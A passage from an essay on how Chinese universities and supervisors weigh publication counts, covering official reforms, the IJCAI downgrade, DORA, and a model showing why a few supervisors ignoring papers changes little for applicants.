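*别让陈旧认知困住本科生* (卢, 2026) argues that research is one of the best ways for undergraduates to learn the foundations, because students who run into a gap in their knowledge have a reason to fill it. It was answering a different article, which urged students to return to their coursework, but the argument applies equally to the view that undergraduates should build foundations before they try to publish. Peking University has offered undergraduates research training since the 1990s. On 卢's view, students pile up papers and prizes because their courses are too easy and leave them with free time. Teachers also mark leniently to avoid the extra work of resits. If so, harder courses might help with admissions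 too, since supervisors could learn more from grades. Xiu would probably agree that research is valuable, and the disagreement is over whether it has to end in a submission.

### Official campaigns against counting papers

The Chinese government has been trying for much longer to make paper counts matter less. An article in China Youth Daily recounts the campaign (杨, 2025). In 2018 Xi Jinping told a national education conference that China had to stop evaluating people only by scores, progression to higher schools, diplomas, papers and academic titles. Tsinghua University issued new principles for academic evaluation in April 2019 and then began to reform how it judges graduate students. A national plan in 2020 set out 22 reform tasks, and the government repeated the aim in its education plan for 2024 to 2035.

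The education and science ministries issued the most specific instructions in early 2020, on the use of papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a database of journals. *高教信息参考* (2020), a digest from Jining Medical University (济宁医学院), summarises them. The ministries said universities should not use SCI figures as the direct basis for promotion or as a condition for hiring, and should avoid setting paper targets for departments or individuals. Evaluators should judge a few representative works, and experts should not let SCI figures replace their own judgement. The Computing Research Association similarly advises reading a candidate's best papers, but these instructions came from the ministries that oversee universities.

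Some institutions have complied at least in part. According to 张, some now judge researchers on a limited number of representative works. In computing, some also give software, datasets and technical reports the same standing as papers.

Other universities kept their quotas. 裴 and 何 (2025) interviewed more than a dozen young academics in the humanities and social sciences. One of them, identified as Wang Qing, became a lecturer in 2020. She received the standard contract shown on the university's website and an individual one that required three papers in leading Chinese journals within three years. Five years later she had published only two as sole author and was close to losing her job. She submitted eight papers in the months after having a baby, and journals rejected all eight.

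Wang works in journalism studies, not computing, and a dozen interviews can't show how common such contracts are, but they do show how a university can follow a reform in public while keeping the old target in private. A university has a strong reason to do this if it hires more people than it can keep. In an interview with 孙 (2026), *港大教授李连江：不应让学者为琐碎谋生耗费生命*, Li Lianjiang, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, says that some mainland universities recruit ten or twenty people to compete for one permanent post. An administrator who must dismiss most of them needs a reason that looks objective, such as the number of papers each has published.

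Much of machine learning was also outside the scope of the 2020 instructions, because they applied to journals in the index and the field publishes mainly at conferences. Computing departments have a separate list for conferences.

### When a conference loses its grade

The China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computing, sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. Chinese universities use these classes to decide promotions and assess performance. Students use them too, which is why the three papers in the rumour have to be class A.

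After the federation lowered IJCAI from A to B on its list, Chinese authors sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 conference, over 60% of the total, 雷峰网 reports. One would expect fewer Chinese submissions after the change, because the same paper earned less credit, and 雷峰网 concludes that people may have overestimated the list's influence. The case is only a partial test of whether authors respond to the list.

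Submissions didn't collapse, but the figures don't rule out an effect from the downgrade, because the article gives no Chinese total for an earlier year. Authors also had to submit in January, so many would have finished most of the work before they could react to a lower grade. The downgrade may have been one reason, besides the new fee, for IJCAI's slow growth that year.

雷峰网 also suggests that the downgrade kept away people who only wanted a class A paper, leaving authors with purer motives. IJCAI accepted 541 Chinese papers, or 13.3% of those submitted, almost the same as its overall rate of 13.5%. If the downgrade had made Chinese papers much better, their acceptance rate might have been higher.

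Even a downgrade that worked perfectly would mostly lead students to submit to another class A conference, much as authors go elsewhere when one venue imposes a cap.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Researchers outside China have made similar promises. The best known is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers drew up at a cell biology meeting in December 2012. Its Chinese translation, *旧金山科研评价宣言*, explains that their main target was the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive. Institutions were using it to judge individual researchers. Signatories promise not to use such figures to judge the quality of a particular paper or to make decisions about hiring, promotion and funding.

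Both individuals and institutions can sign DORA, which gives it an advantage over Han's pledge, because a university can change its own promotion rules. An appeal by the China Association for Science and Technology about conduct in international research (*关于国际合作科研行为的倡议*) also lists DORA among the recognised codes that Chinese researchers should respect.

DORA's effect on hiring is much less clear. The number of signatures shows how many people approve of the principle, not whether committees now choose different candidates. A university can delete impact factors from its forms while its committee members still recognise the names of famous journals. Measuring the effect would require comparing appointments before and after institutions signed with appointments at similar institutions that didn't. Without that comparison, DORA gives little reason to expect a declaration alone to change hiring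 decisions.

DORA also fits machine learning only loosely. Employers in the field rarely need impact factors, because they count papers at NeurIPS or ICML directly. DORA's principle still applies, since they are judging a paper by where it appeared. But a committee could give up impact factors and still count conference papers as before.

### One selector among many

A single supervisor who stops counting papers has little effect on students, because they apply to many supervisors at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student writes to 20 supervisors who each decide independently. Those who count papers offer a place to 10% of applicants with a paper and 2% of those without, while those who don't count them offer a place to 10% of both groups.

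| Supervisors who ignore paper counts | Chance of at least one offer, no paper | Chance with a paper | Gain from having a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 33% | 88% | 55 points |
| 1 of 20 | 39% | 88% | 49 points |
| 10 of 20 | 72% | 88% | 16 points |
| 20 of 20 | 88% | 88% | 0 points |

If only one supervisor stops favouring applicants with papers, a paper still helps a student almost as much as before, so a sensible student keeps writing. Most of the advantage disappears if half of supervisors stop, because the student needs only one offer. This is a good argument for a joint pledge, and for publishing the names so that students without papers know whom to apply to. But the 120 signatories are a small share of the supervisors whom computing students might approach, given that Cheng alone wrote about 300 letters.

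The example also overstates the benefit of everyone changing. Supervisors have a fixed number of places, so they couldn't offer one to 10% of a much larger pool. *Baoyan* places are also limited. *告别刷题*, an essay about students who drill exercises to protect their grades, points out that each student acts rationally, but together they create more work without creating more places. The same is true of students who compete by writing papers. If supervisors ignored papers, students would compete on whatever replaced them.

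That might be no less tiring. Qin applied to a group that picked out more than 200 students and sorted them through interviews, assigned tasks and internships. Spending half an hour on each of 200 applications would take a supervisor 100 hours, and a trial internship shifts much of the selection work onto the applicants. Cheng had already written his papers when he was working for six groups at once. A student without papers might have to do more of this work to prove the same ability.

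Westlake University, where Xiu works, had already stressed to prospective academics and doctoral students that papers weren't everything, according to an editor's note in *都说不唯论文，那我们发表论文是为了什么* (黄, 2021). The note adds that this doesn't mean ignoring papers or not publishing them. Five years later, students elsewhere were still trying to collect three papers. Westlake may well have chosen better students as a result of its approach, just as Han benefited from taking the applicant with no publications. A supervisor can gain in this way even if no other supervisor does the same.

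The Global Research Council, an association of funding agencies, calls in *负责任的科研评审行动倡议* for a more united effort to change how institutions assess research, and invites its members to join a working group. Funders have more influence than individual supervisors because universities want their money. They could, for example, limit applicants to listing five papers.

The effect of Han's pledge also depends on what happens after admission. A student who gets a doctoral place without any papers may still need several to graduate, and more to find a job. One signatory hopes change will start with the people who select students, reasoning that students publish largely to impress top universities and will adjust once those universities care less about papers. The signatories could help by reporting each year how many of the students they admitted had no papers, so that applicants wouldn't have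 to rely on rumour.
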